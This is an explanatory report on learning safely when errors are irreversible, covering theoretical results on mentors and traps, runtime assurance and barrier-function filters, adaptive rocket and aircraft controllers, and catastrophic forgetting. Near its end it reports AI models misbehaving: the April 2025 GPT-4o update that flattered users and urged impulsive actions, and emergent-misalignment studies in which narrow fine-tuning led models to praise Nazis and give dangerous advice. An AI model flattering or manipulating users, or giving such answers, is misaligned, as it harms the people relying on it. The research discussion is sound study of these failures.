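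Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, measured the effect in simulated robots. In their simplest task, a learner steers an object past a trap, a region that pulls the object inwards more strongly than the learner can push back. With the trap at a quarter of its full setting, 63 per cent of test runs ended in it, and at the full setting 93 per cent did. In a copy of the task with the same layout but a pull weak enough for the learner to escape, no runs ended in the trap. This is good evidence that irreversibility, rather than the difficulty of the route, caused the failures.

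One learner, which planned with a model of its surroundings, got trapped during exploration before it found a way to cross the region at speed. A real machine might not have had another attempt. The researchers also tried an ideal safety filter with exact information about which states were recoverable. It kept the object out of the trap at every setting, but at the two highest settings the object never reached its goal.

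### Why curiosity kills the agent

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) considered a weaker aim than low regret. An asymptotically optimal agent only has to act, eventually, as well as it can from wherever it has ended up, so even an agent in a trap can qualify. They proved that if this guarantee has to hold in every environment a computer could simulate, then with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to reach any situation in which it could be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that has no way to destroy itself probably can't do much else either.

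The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions 50 times with poor results and plans never to try it again. Its experience so far is also consistent with an environment in which the 51st attempt would bring maximum reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every environment cannot ignore this possibility. If each attempt has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, endless attempts will certainly destroy it.

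The theorem applies only if the real environment does not already offer almost perfect rewards forever. It also gives no time by which harm must occur, so a machine with a ten-year working life might come to no harm. Designers can also avoid the conclusion if they can rule out some environments in advance, but this requires knowing something about the hazard before the agent meets it.

An agent can also give up the guarantee. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action reliably gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing but may at some unknown time start giving 1 permanently. A learner that tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing puts the chance that it will ever give a reward at about 1 in 103. At this learner's discount rate, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so it sensibly stops trying and may never get the larger reward.

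### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. Since it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and its reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

An approximate version of Mentee ran on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It collected more reward than the mentor and outperformed three agents that explored for themselves and fell into traps. Mentee explores safely, but it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

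In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a stronger result for a smaller class of problems. The learner begins with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. From time to time, it picks one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. This rule works because Kosoy assumes the advisor never enters a trap.

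The advisor must also have some small chance of taking the best action in every state. The learner can then eventually perform much better than the advisor, because it learns which of the advisor's safe actions are best. If the learner plans over h steps, its regret grows as h^(3/4) and its number of requests for help grows as h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, planning over 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 requests for help.

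However, the regret bound has large constants. It includes the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. With that factor alone, the bound guarantees nothing until the learner plans over more than a trillion steps. The learner may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

### When occasional questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often a learner needs to ask a mentor for help. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding it for the whole run. The learner never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. They proved that if the share of steps on which the learner asks falls to zero as runs get longer, the worst-case chance of catastrophe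 tends to 1. This holds even when the mentor is perfectly safe and similar situations carry similar risks.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two possible actions. The range is divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss decides which action is safe in each. The wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. In a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 questions can find the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

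Here an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Real rules are often simpler. If a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and brakes at 30 metres, the learner can infer that the mentor would also brake at 20.

Theorists measure the complexity of a set of possible rules by its VC dimension or its Littlestone dimension. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the learner can bring both its extra risk compared with the mentor and how often it asks questions towards zero. A finite VC dimension is also enough, provided that the situations are reasonably spread out and not chosen to make the learner fail. The total extra risk has to vanish, not just the average per step, because a single fatal error in a million steps barely changes the average.

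### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Its algorithm assigns a weight to each policy in a known set of candidates. For a car that can brake or continue, each step would go as follows.

1. The learner observes the state, such as the car's speed and the distance to an obstacle.
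2. The candidate policies vote, and the learner picks an action at random in proportion to the weights. Suppose it picks "continue".
3. It searches its stored examples for the most similar state in which the mentor continued.
4. If no such state is close enough, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the example.
5. If one is close enough, it continues without waiting for advice.
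6. On a small random share of steps, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights. Every policy that disagreed with the mentor keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and the learner then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the search for a similar example limits the harm each time. The second limit depends on an assumption called local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action a in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

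|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

In other words, using the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the risk only slightly. The extra risk over the whole run is then at most L times the distance threshold times the number of departures from the mentor. If L is 0.1, the threshold is 0.01 and the learner departs 20 times, the extra risk is at most 0.02. The learner uses a smaller threshold for longer runs, so this bound tends to zero even though the number of departures grows.

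A catastrophe can eliminate at most the reward from all T steps, so regret also stays small if the chance of catastrophe is small enough. Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite state space with irreversible errors.

### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantee compares the learner with its mentor, so it provides almost no assurance if the mentor is bad. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error on each step survives 10,000 steps with probability of about 0.37. A learner that copies this mentor perfectly has no regret relative to it and the same chance of dying. Kosoy's learner can improve on its advisor's ordinary performance, but it needs an advisor who never enters a trap. The 2025 proof also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule, but a human mentor such as a surgeon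 may decide differently at the end of a night shift.

The mentor must also answer before the learner acts. In another of Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, a robot arm had to stop a cube from sliding off a table. On one of the hardest settings, a learned monitor scored 0.976 at telling unrecoverable states from recoverable ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The cube still ended up out of reach in about 95 per cent of runs, whether or not the monitor intervened. The arm could not get in front of the cube, so a human called at that point could have done little more.

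A more serious weakness is that the learner needs an accurate measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an accurate measure has to place them far apart. A measure can also leave out something important. A system that recorded the route and speed of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* but not its extra weight might have classified the ship's state as familiar.

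Detecting danger from camera images has similar limits. When Shaik and Venkataraman asked a vision-language model directly whether states were recoverable, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features scored above 0.95, but such classifiers did not carry over to tasks with a different structure. A learner is therefore most likely to lack a reliable warning in new kinds of situations, where it most needs one.

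The number of dimensions, n, is the number of measurements needed to describe a state. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound on their average per step shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Bound per step after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | 10,000 |
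| 2 | 10 per cent | 1 million |
| 10 | 53 per cent | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93 per cent | 10^202 |

For a camera-guided robot, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing within any realistic time. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that examples collected beforehand could improve them a lot. They also note that an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes every error is recoverable. The slow progress seems to come mainly from having to cover a large space of situations, not from the risk of irreversible errors.

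### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the learner can either abstain and receive a reward of zero or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. That policy may cause unlimited losses elsewhere, but its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

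Their algorithm draws a boundary around familiar situations and abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and tries the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there. The boundary is wider for longer runs, which can absorb larger losses. Average regret tends to zero if situations keep coming from the same fixed distribution, though this convergence too becomes very slow in high dimensions. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can give such a guarantee, because the learner has nowhere safe to start.

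Caution can matter from the first step. Liaw and Plaut show that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always tries the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret.

This approach requires that doing nothing is safe. A trading program can decline a trade, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop flying. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that a long enough run can make up for any error in their model. A loss equal to 1,000 steps of reward ruins a run of 1,000 steps, but a run of a million steps can recover from it. The model therefore represents very large but recoverable losses better than it represents deaths.

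None of these algorithms makes much use of near misses. Plaut and colleagues suggest this as future work, and give the example of someone becoming more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, and the child learns from the smaller injuries. Parents can do this because they already know that stairs and traffic are dangerous, but the designers of a new machine may not know which hazards to guard against.

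## Adapting within fixed limits

Designers can use a learning controller they do not fully trust if a non-learning component limits the harm it can do. That component may restrict how far the learner can change a controller that already works, switch to a simple backup when the system nears an unsafe state, or check each command before it reaches the machine. Designers must derive these limits from a model of the process, so errors in the model carry over to the limits.

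### Small corrections to a working controller

In 1984 a B-1A bomber crashed after its crew changed the sweep of the wings without moving fuel to rebalance it. The aircraft became less stable than its fixed control system could handle. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, cites this as an example of a sudden change that an adaptive controller might survive.

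NASA tested the idea on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter with two canards, which are extra control surfaces ahead of the wings. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and a small neural network added corrections when the response differed from that of a reference model. The network was little more than a weighted sum of the controller's signals, and it learned by changing the weights.

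Engineers limited the size of each weight and set dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors that fairly aggressive manoeuvres produced in simulations without failures. The learning software ran on a separate research computer, while the flight-critical computers enforced limits and monitored safety.

To simulate damage, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards moved. A useful measure of the effect is how far the control gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The table shows Bosworth's measurements, converted from decibels.

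| Severity of simulated failure | Possible fall in gain without adaptation | Possible fall in gain with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 46 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 1.00 | 30 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 1.25 | 25 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 1.50 | 18 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 1.75 | 7 per cent | not yet flown |

Adaptation restored most of the lost margin, but a pilot would still notice the difference between the aircraft and its reference model. The learning did not settle either. At a severity of 1.50, the pilot twice moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The weights were still changing during the second run, and one of them reached its limit.

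The changes kept raising the control gain, which improved the match with the reference model but brought the gain closer to its upper limit for stability. This looks like the parameter drift that destabilised the simple adaptive controller in the earlier example. Bosworth notes that the network had no measurement of its stability margin, so it would respond only once oscillations began. He suggests adding one.

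### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System is a long, flexible rocket full of sloshing fuel. Its main controller uses gains that engineers calculated in advance for each part of the flight. An adaptive part multiplies the controller's output by a number, k, which is normally 1. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, explain that the designers wanted it to help in unexpected conditions but otherwise to "do no harm". Leaving out some filtering, k follows the rule

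k′/c = E − S − (k − 1),

where c sets the speed of adaptation. E grows when the rocket responds less than a reference model predicts, and S grows when the commands contain rapid oscillations. If E stays at 0.5 and S at zero, k settles at 1.5. When the error disappears, k returns to 1. In the early version, k had to stay between 0.5 and 2.

The last term is a form of leakage, but it pulls k back towards 1 instead of zero. Engineers have already checked the setting k = 1. The X-15's controller inspired the oscillation term, but the rocket's controller does not keep raising its gain until it oscillates.

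A rocket that is stable at every fixed value of k may still become unstable if k keeps changing. NASA checked whether any variation in k within the permitted range could destabilise the rocket. In standard simulations, the main controller handled the usual variations and the adaptive part hardly acted, so engineers had to invent extreme cases to try to break the system. In simulation, adaptation added an average of 5 decibels to the stability margin, so the gain could be about 1.8 times as high before the rocket became unstable.

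In 2013 NASA also tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter, using an onboard computer to make it respond in pitch like the much larger rocket. The fighter flew 95 rocket-like trajectories. In a separate test, described in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode* by VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues, engineers measured how the fighter's own fuselage vibrated, then added a filter that would make the controller amplify the vibration. They predicted a gain about 1.46 times the stable limit. Halving k would reduce this to 0.73 times the limit, so they had chosen an instability that the adaptive part should be able to stop, and it did so in flight.

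Two pilots also steered by hand on 25 trajectories, some with adaptation and some without. Hanson, Miller and colleagues report mixed results in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*. In one test without adaptation, a pilot's commands made the simulated fuel slosh until the rocket exceeded its load limit after about 48 seconds. The same pilot completed the trajectory with adaptation. In another test, the simulated rocket bent too far on every attempt, but adaptation delayed this considerably.

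When nothing was wrong with the rocket, adaptation increased both the pilot's workload and the tracking error in three of four comparisons. The controller treated quick stick movements as unwanted oscillation and lowered k. The rocket then responded more slowly, so the pilot moved the stick more aggressively, which lowered k further. During one attempt with wind shear and actuator failures, k swung between its minimum and maximum.

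The limits worked as intended throughout, but they did not prevent this interaction. The designers had assumed that rapid oscillation in the commands meant the gain was too high, but a pilot could produce such oscillation for other reasons. Hanson and colleagues recommended against combining manual steering with the adaptive part until the design changed.

On the uncrewed Artemis I launch in November 2022, k stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw as the boosters burned out, when engineers had expected more adjustment. They later attributed larger variations in roll than they had predicted to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel, so a small, harmless adjustment helped them improve their model of the rocket.

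Artemis II carried four astronauts in April 2026. In its early assessment, NASA (2026) reported that the rocket had put their spacecraft accurately on course, but gave no figures for the adaptive part of the controller. Two launches without a loss rule out only loss rates above about 78 per cent. Confidence in the controller therefore has to come mainly from the tests, where engineers could make things go wrong on purpose.

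### A simple backup

The 2013 tests could repeatedly simulate the loss of the rocket because the F/A-18 had backups. When the simulated rocket exceeded its load or bending limits, the experimental controller disengaged. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* (VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes an aircraft that could detect failures and revert automatically to a fail-safe mode, with a test pilot on board.

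The computer scientist Lui Sha had developed a general version of this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes pairing a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller run while the system is inside its safe set, the states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. Just before the system would leave this set, the monitor switches control to the simple controller. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had new flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers now usually call the approach runtime assurance.

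Runtime assurance avoids part of the problem that Littlewood and Strigini described, because engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, not that the complex controller is reliable. The monitor and backup can be much simpler than the controller, which may even learn during operation.

The complex controller's behaviour still affects the risk. Suppose the backup fails in 1 takeover in 10,000. If the complex controller triggers a takeover every 100 hours, accidents will happen about once in a million hours. If it becomes faster but riskier and triggers one every hour, accidents will happen about once in 10,000 hours. Training can cause this by rewarding speed without penalising takeovers. However, takeovers are also near misses that engineers can count and study without anyone getting hurt.

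The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second and the backup slows it at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop once it starts braking. If the monitor and brakes take 0.8 seconds to respond, the car travels another 16 metres first, so the monitor has to act when the wall is at least 56 metres away.

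On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, and it would need 66 metres to stop. If the monitor still switches at 56 metres, the car hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. The monitor and the backup both worked as intended, but the designers calculated the safe set for a dry road.

Switching earlier would allow for wet roads but interrupt normal driving more often. US Air Force F-16 fighters have a system that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and many would turn off a system that kept interfering, so the designers made it wait until almost the last moment to act.

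### Checking every command

A backup controller takes over from the learner completely, while a filter based on a control barrier function leaves the learner in control and changes its commands only as much as the safety rule requires.

The barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows a command only if

h′ ≥ −αh,

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If the rule holds at every moment, h cannot fall below zero.

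Take a tank whose level x rises at a rate u that the learner controls. The level must not exceed 10, so h is 10 − x. With α at 0.5, the rule becomes

u ≤ 0.5(10 − x).

At a level of 8, the cap on u is 1, so the filter passes a command of 0.7 from the learner unchanged and reduces a command of 3 to 1. If time is in minutes, even a learner that always fills the tank as fast as the rule allows halves the remaining gap to 10 every 1.4 minutes and never reaches 10.

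Now suppose a leaking valve adds 0.3 per minute, and the model leaves it out. At the cap, the level changes at a rate of 0.5(10 − x) + 0.3. Starting from 8, it passes 10 after about 2.9 minutes and settles at 10.6. That is 0.6 above the guaranteed limit, even though the filter enforced the rule the whole time.

The level settles at 10.6 only if the pump can also drain the tank. The rule then requires u to be −0.3, which cancels the leak. If the pump can only add water, the filter can at most turn it off, and the level keeps rising by 0.3 per minute.

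Tightening the limit to 9.4 restores safety for leaks of up to 0.3, because the level then settles at 10 or below. But if there is no leak, the learner can fill the tank only to 9.4. Measuring the leak recovers most of the lost capacity. If the measurement is accurate to within 0.05, the designer can subtract the measured leak from the cap on u and use a limit of 9.9 to allow for the measurement error.

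| Rule for u | Final level, no leak | Final level, leak of 0.3 | Final level, leak of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5(10 − x) | 10 | 10.6 | 11 |
| At most 0.5(9.4 − x) | 9.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| At most 0.5(9.9 − x) minus the measured leak | 9.8 to 10 | 9.8 to 10 | 9.8 to 10 |

The learner can measure the leak well away from the limit. If the pump adds 0.4 per minute at a level of 5 and the level rises by 0.7, the leak adds the other 0.3. A wrong estimate at that level does no harm, and someone can correct it before the tank is nearly full.

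Before learning starts, the designer also needs to know where the limit is, whether the pump can drain the tank, how large the leak might be, and how quickly it can change. If the leak jumped from 0.3 to 0.8 after it was measured, the level would head towards 10.9 until someone measured the leak again.

A larger α reduces the overshoot, which equals the leak divided by α. With α at 3, the overshoot is only 0.1. But the cap at a level of 8 rises from 1 to 6, so the pump can run much faster near the top and must slow down more abruptly. A slow valve might then cause an overflow by itself.

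Moving machines have a similar problem, because they cannot change speed instantly. A robot arm moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. A filter that first responds 0.2 metres from a wall responds too late to avoid hitting it, so the barrier must depend on speed as well as position.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that limits a robot's accelerations, combining limits on joint position, speed, torque and collisions in one calculation. They tested it on robots that had learned their movements by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. A Unitree H1 humanoid using a policy trained with safety constraints broke its limits 10.04 times per second without the filter and 0.80 times per second with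 it. On a Kinova robot arm, the filter eliminated violations.

This is a large improvement, but the humanoid still broke a limit about 48 times a minute. Some violations may be slight, such as a joint moving a little too fast. The filter also helped the robot keep going during aggressive movements without safety shutdowns. Muraccioli and colleagues applied the filter only after training, so these figures do not show how safely a robot could learn with it.

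### Reinforcement learning under constraints

When a learner chooses from a list of separate actions, a filter called a shield can block the dangerous ones. Designers usually work out the shield in advance, but in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), the learner built it from its own mistakes. After each catastrophic action, it stored the action and the situation in a table and never took that action in that situation again.

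Suppose 50 cars could each make the same 200 catastrophic mistakes. If each car learned alone, they might make 10,000 mistakes in total. With a shared table, they would make at most 200, provided that each car received every update before it could repeat a mistake. That is far better, but the table can prevent a mistake only after one car has made it. The Navy's book of historical errors has the same weakness.

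The method also assumes that the learner can identify the mistake. A crash may become unavoidable several seconds before impact, so blocking only the car's last action would not help. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding the action that made the crash unavoidable by running a simulator backwards or asking accident investigators. In their toy environment, the learner with the shield took fewer catastrophic actions and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. A plain table would not work for a real car, which never encounters exactly the same situation twice.

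*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner meant to avoid even the first mistake. The learner starts with a policy that is safe in a small region, an approximate model of the machine, and a Lyapunov function, which falls as the machine settles, like the energy of a marble in a bowl. The model includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. The learner treats a region as safe only if the Lyapunov function falls throughout it under every version of the machine consistent with the data. Within that region, it then experiments where the model is most uncertain. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so the learner can often show that a larger region is safe.

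In a test on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to balance upright, the pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy performed better than the first. This result is close to ideal, though for a very simple machine. The method checks states on a grid, and a pendulum's state needs only two numbers, its angle and its speed. With 100 grid points for each number, the method has to check 10,000 states for the pendulum, but 10^24 for a drone described by 12 numbers.

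Later work has used more complicated machines, usually with weaker guarantees. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a learner can find the best safe policy while a filter corrects its actions. In its experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching pillars or crossing a wall. One type of filter prevented all violations. Another, a neural network without a formal guarantee, greatly reduced them during training but did not eliminate them.

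*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on violations that holds with high probability throughout training if the initial policy is safe. If it is unsafe, violations fall to the same bound as training proceeds. Policies trained this way later controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid and steered a small Crazyflie drone between waypoints without collisions.

The policies were trained in simulation and then used on the real robots without further training. A fall in a simulator damages nothing, so a bound on violations there protects no one directly. The hardware results are evidence only about the finished policies. The bound would matter more for a robot that kept learning in a factory, where its mistakes could cause harm.

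### When caution prevents learning

Strict limits can slow learning and worsen final performance, as Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They thought some of this loss was unnecessary, because a limit may restrict a robot moving away from danger as much as one moving towards it. Their method uses the direction of movement to enforce the limit only when necessary. In simulated control tasks, it gave a better balance between safety and performance.

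In the tank example, caution can stop operation altogether. With α at 0.5, each extra 0.1 of possible leak lowers the safe limit by 0.2. A designer who thinks the leak might be as large as 1 would begin with a limit of 8, which leaves plenty of room to run the pump and measure the leak. But if the designer allows for a leak of 5, the limit falls to zero and the pump can never run.

An operator could still measure an ordinary leak by watching the level with the pump off. That would not work for a leak that appears only while the pump runs, for example because pressure forces a valve open. To learn about that leak, the operator would have to run the pump briefly and accept some risk, or test the valve on a separate rig where an overflow would do little harm.

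## AI systems: frozen after training or still learning

The adaptive part of the Space Launch System's controller adjusts a single number within fixed limits. A modern AI model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its developers cannot say what most of them do individually. They usually train the model before release and then freeze it, so its parameters stay the same while people use it.

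### Training, freezing and retraining

During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers of a language model first repeat this over a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewarding it for good answers.

A frozen chatbot can still appear to learn when only its input changes. It can refer to something the user wrote five minutes ago, because the program feeds the earlier conversation back into the model with each new message. Its developer can also change its behaviour by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

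Many developers periodically collect new data, train a new version of their model, test it and replace the old one. A model that learns during use adjusts its parameters as new cases arrive, and nobody reviews each change.

Whether a model is frozen, retrained periodically or learning during use affects how long its test results stay relevant. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic tests without a serious failure. For a frozen model, the result holds as long as real cases resemble the test cases. If the developer retrains the model every month, each version needs its own 3,000 tests, or 36,000 a year, unless there is good reason to carry over some of the old evidence. A model that learns during use may differ from the tested version within minutes. If 1,000 hospitals each have a copy that learns from that hospital's patients, there will soon be 1,000 different models.

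If a model keeps learning in use, tests of its initial version are weak evidence of how it will behave later. Its developer has to test the learning rule as well, or rely on runtime assurance. Accidents are also harder to investigate. Investigators can rerun a frozen model on the same input, but to do this with a learning model they need a copy saved just before the accident.

### Catastrophic forgetting

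When a neural network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a 1989 experiment, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network sums that added one, then sums that added two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to do the first.

A model with two parameters can show how this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old task, the input (1, 1) should give 2, and the model gets this right with both parameters at 1. In the new task, the input (1, 0) should give 3, but the model gives 1. Training on the new task alone changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero.

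| Training | w₁ and w₂ | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) | Untested input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| New task, stopped halfway | 2 and 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| New task, completed | 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both tasks together | 3 and −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg called this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. Here, stability also means that a network keeps what it has learned, while plasticity is its capacity to learn more. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, solves the problem in the table. However, it also reverses the sign of the output for an input that neither task uses, and a developer who tests only the two tasks would not notice.

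Forgetting remains a problem in much larger networks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters. It fell by 71 per cent with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals alone. With the researchers' method, it fell by only 11 per cent, although the model learned as much new material. That method changes only the memory entries that the new facts use much more than older data do.

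This is a big improvement, but it requires a model with a special kind of memory, and the losses could add up. If each update removed 11 per cent of the remaining score, only about 31 per cent would be left after ten updates. An average score also doesn't show which knowledge the model has lost. In a control system, it might lose the response to a rare emergency, and nobody would notice until that emergency happened.

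### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

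The update went through four kinds of checks before release:

- Automated tests of subjects such as maths, coding and behaviour in conversation generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly looked for harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

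OpenAI released the update because the measured results were good. The trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had been added to the training. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both the training and the trial. The Browns Ferry fire similarly disabled several safety systems because their cables shared a space.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could recover quickly because it had kept that version and controlled every copy from one place. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and restoring the old model could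 not undo anything users had already done on the updated model's advice.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over bad behaviour even if the measured results looked good. The second change is more useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to test for. It gives the experts' unease some formal weight in release decisions, which the warnings of Morton Thiokol's engineers lacked before *Challenger*'s launch.

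### Narrow training with wide effects

The GPT-4o update was meant to change how the model talked to people, so a fault in its manner was foreseeable. But fine-tuning can also affect behaviour unrelated to its purpose. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

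Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the rate of bad answers was about 20 per cent on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate. In the controls summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, so the cause was apparently not training on code in itself.

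Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got similar behaviour by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, and by rewarding another model for wrong answers. They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that normally accompanies text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. One plausible explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its training text, and becoming more like a bad one is an easy way to fit bad examples.

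The effect varies across other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models it tested. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Size doesn't fully explain the variation, because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a substantial effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six small models showed a significant effect.

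At first the problem also looked easy to fix. Wang and colleagues gave their misaligned GPT-4o just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of bad answers to about 0.1 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the coding task before their behaviour deteriorated. Stopping training at that point avoided the measured misalignment and kept an average of 93 per cent of the new skill.

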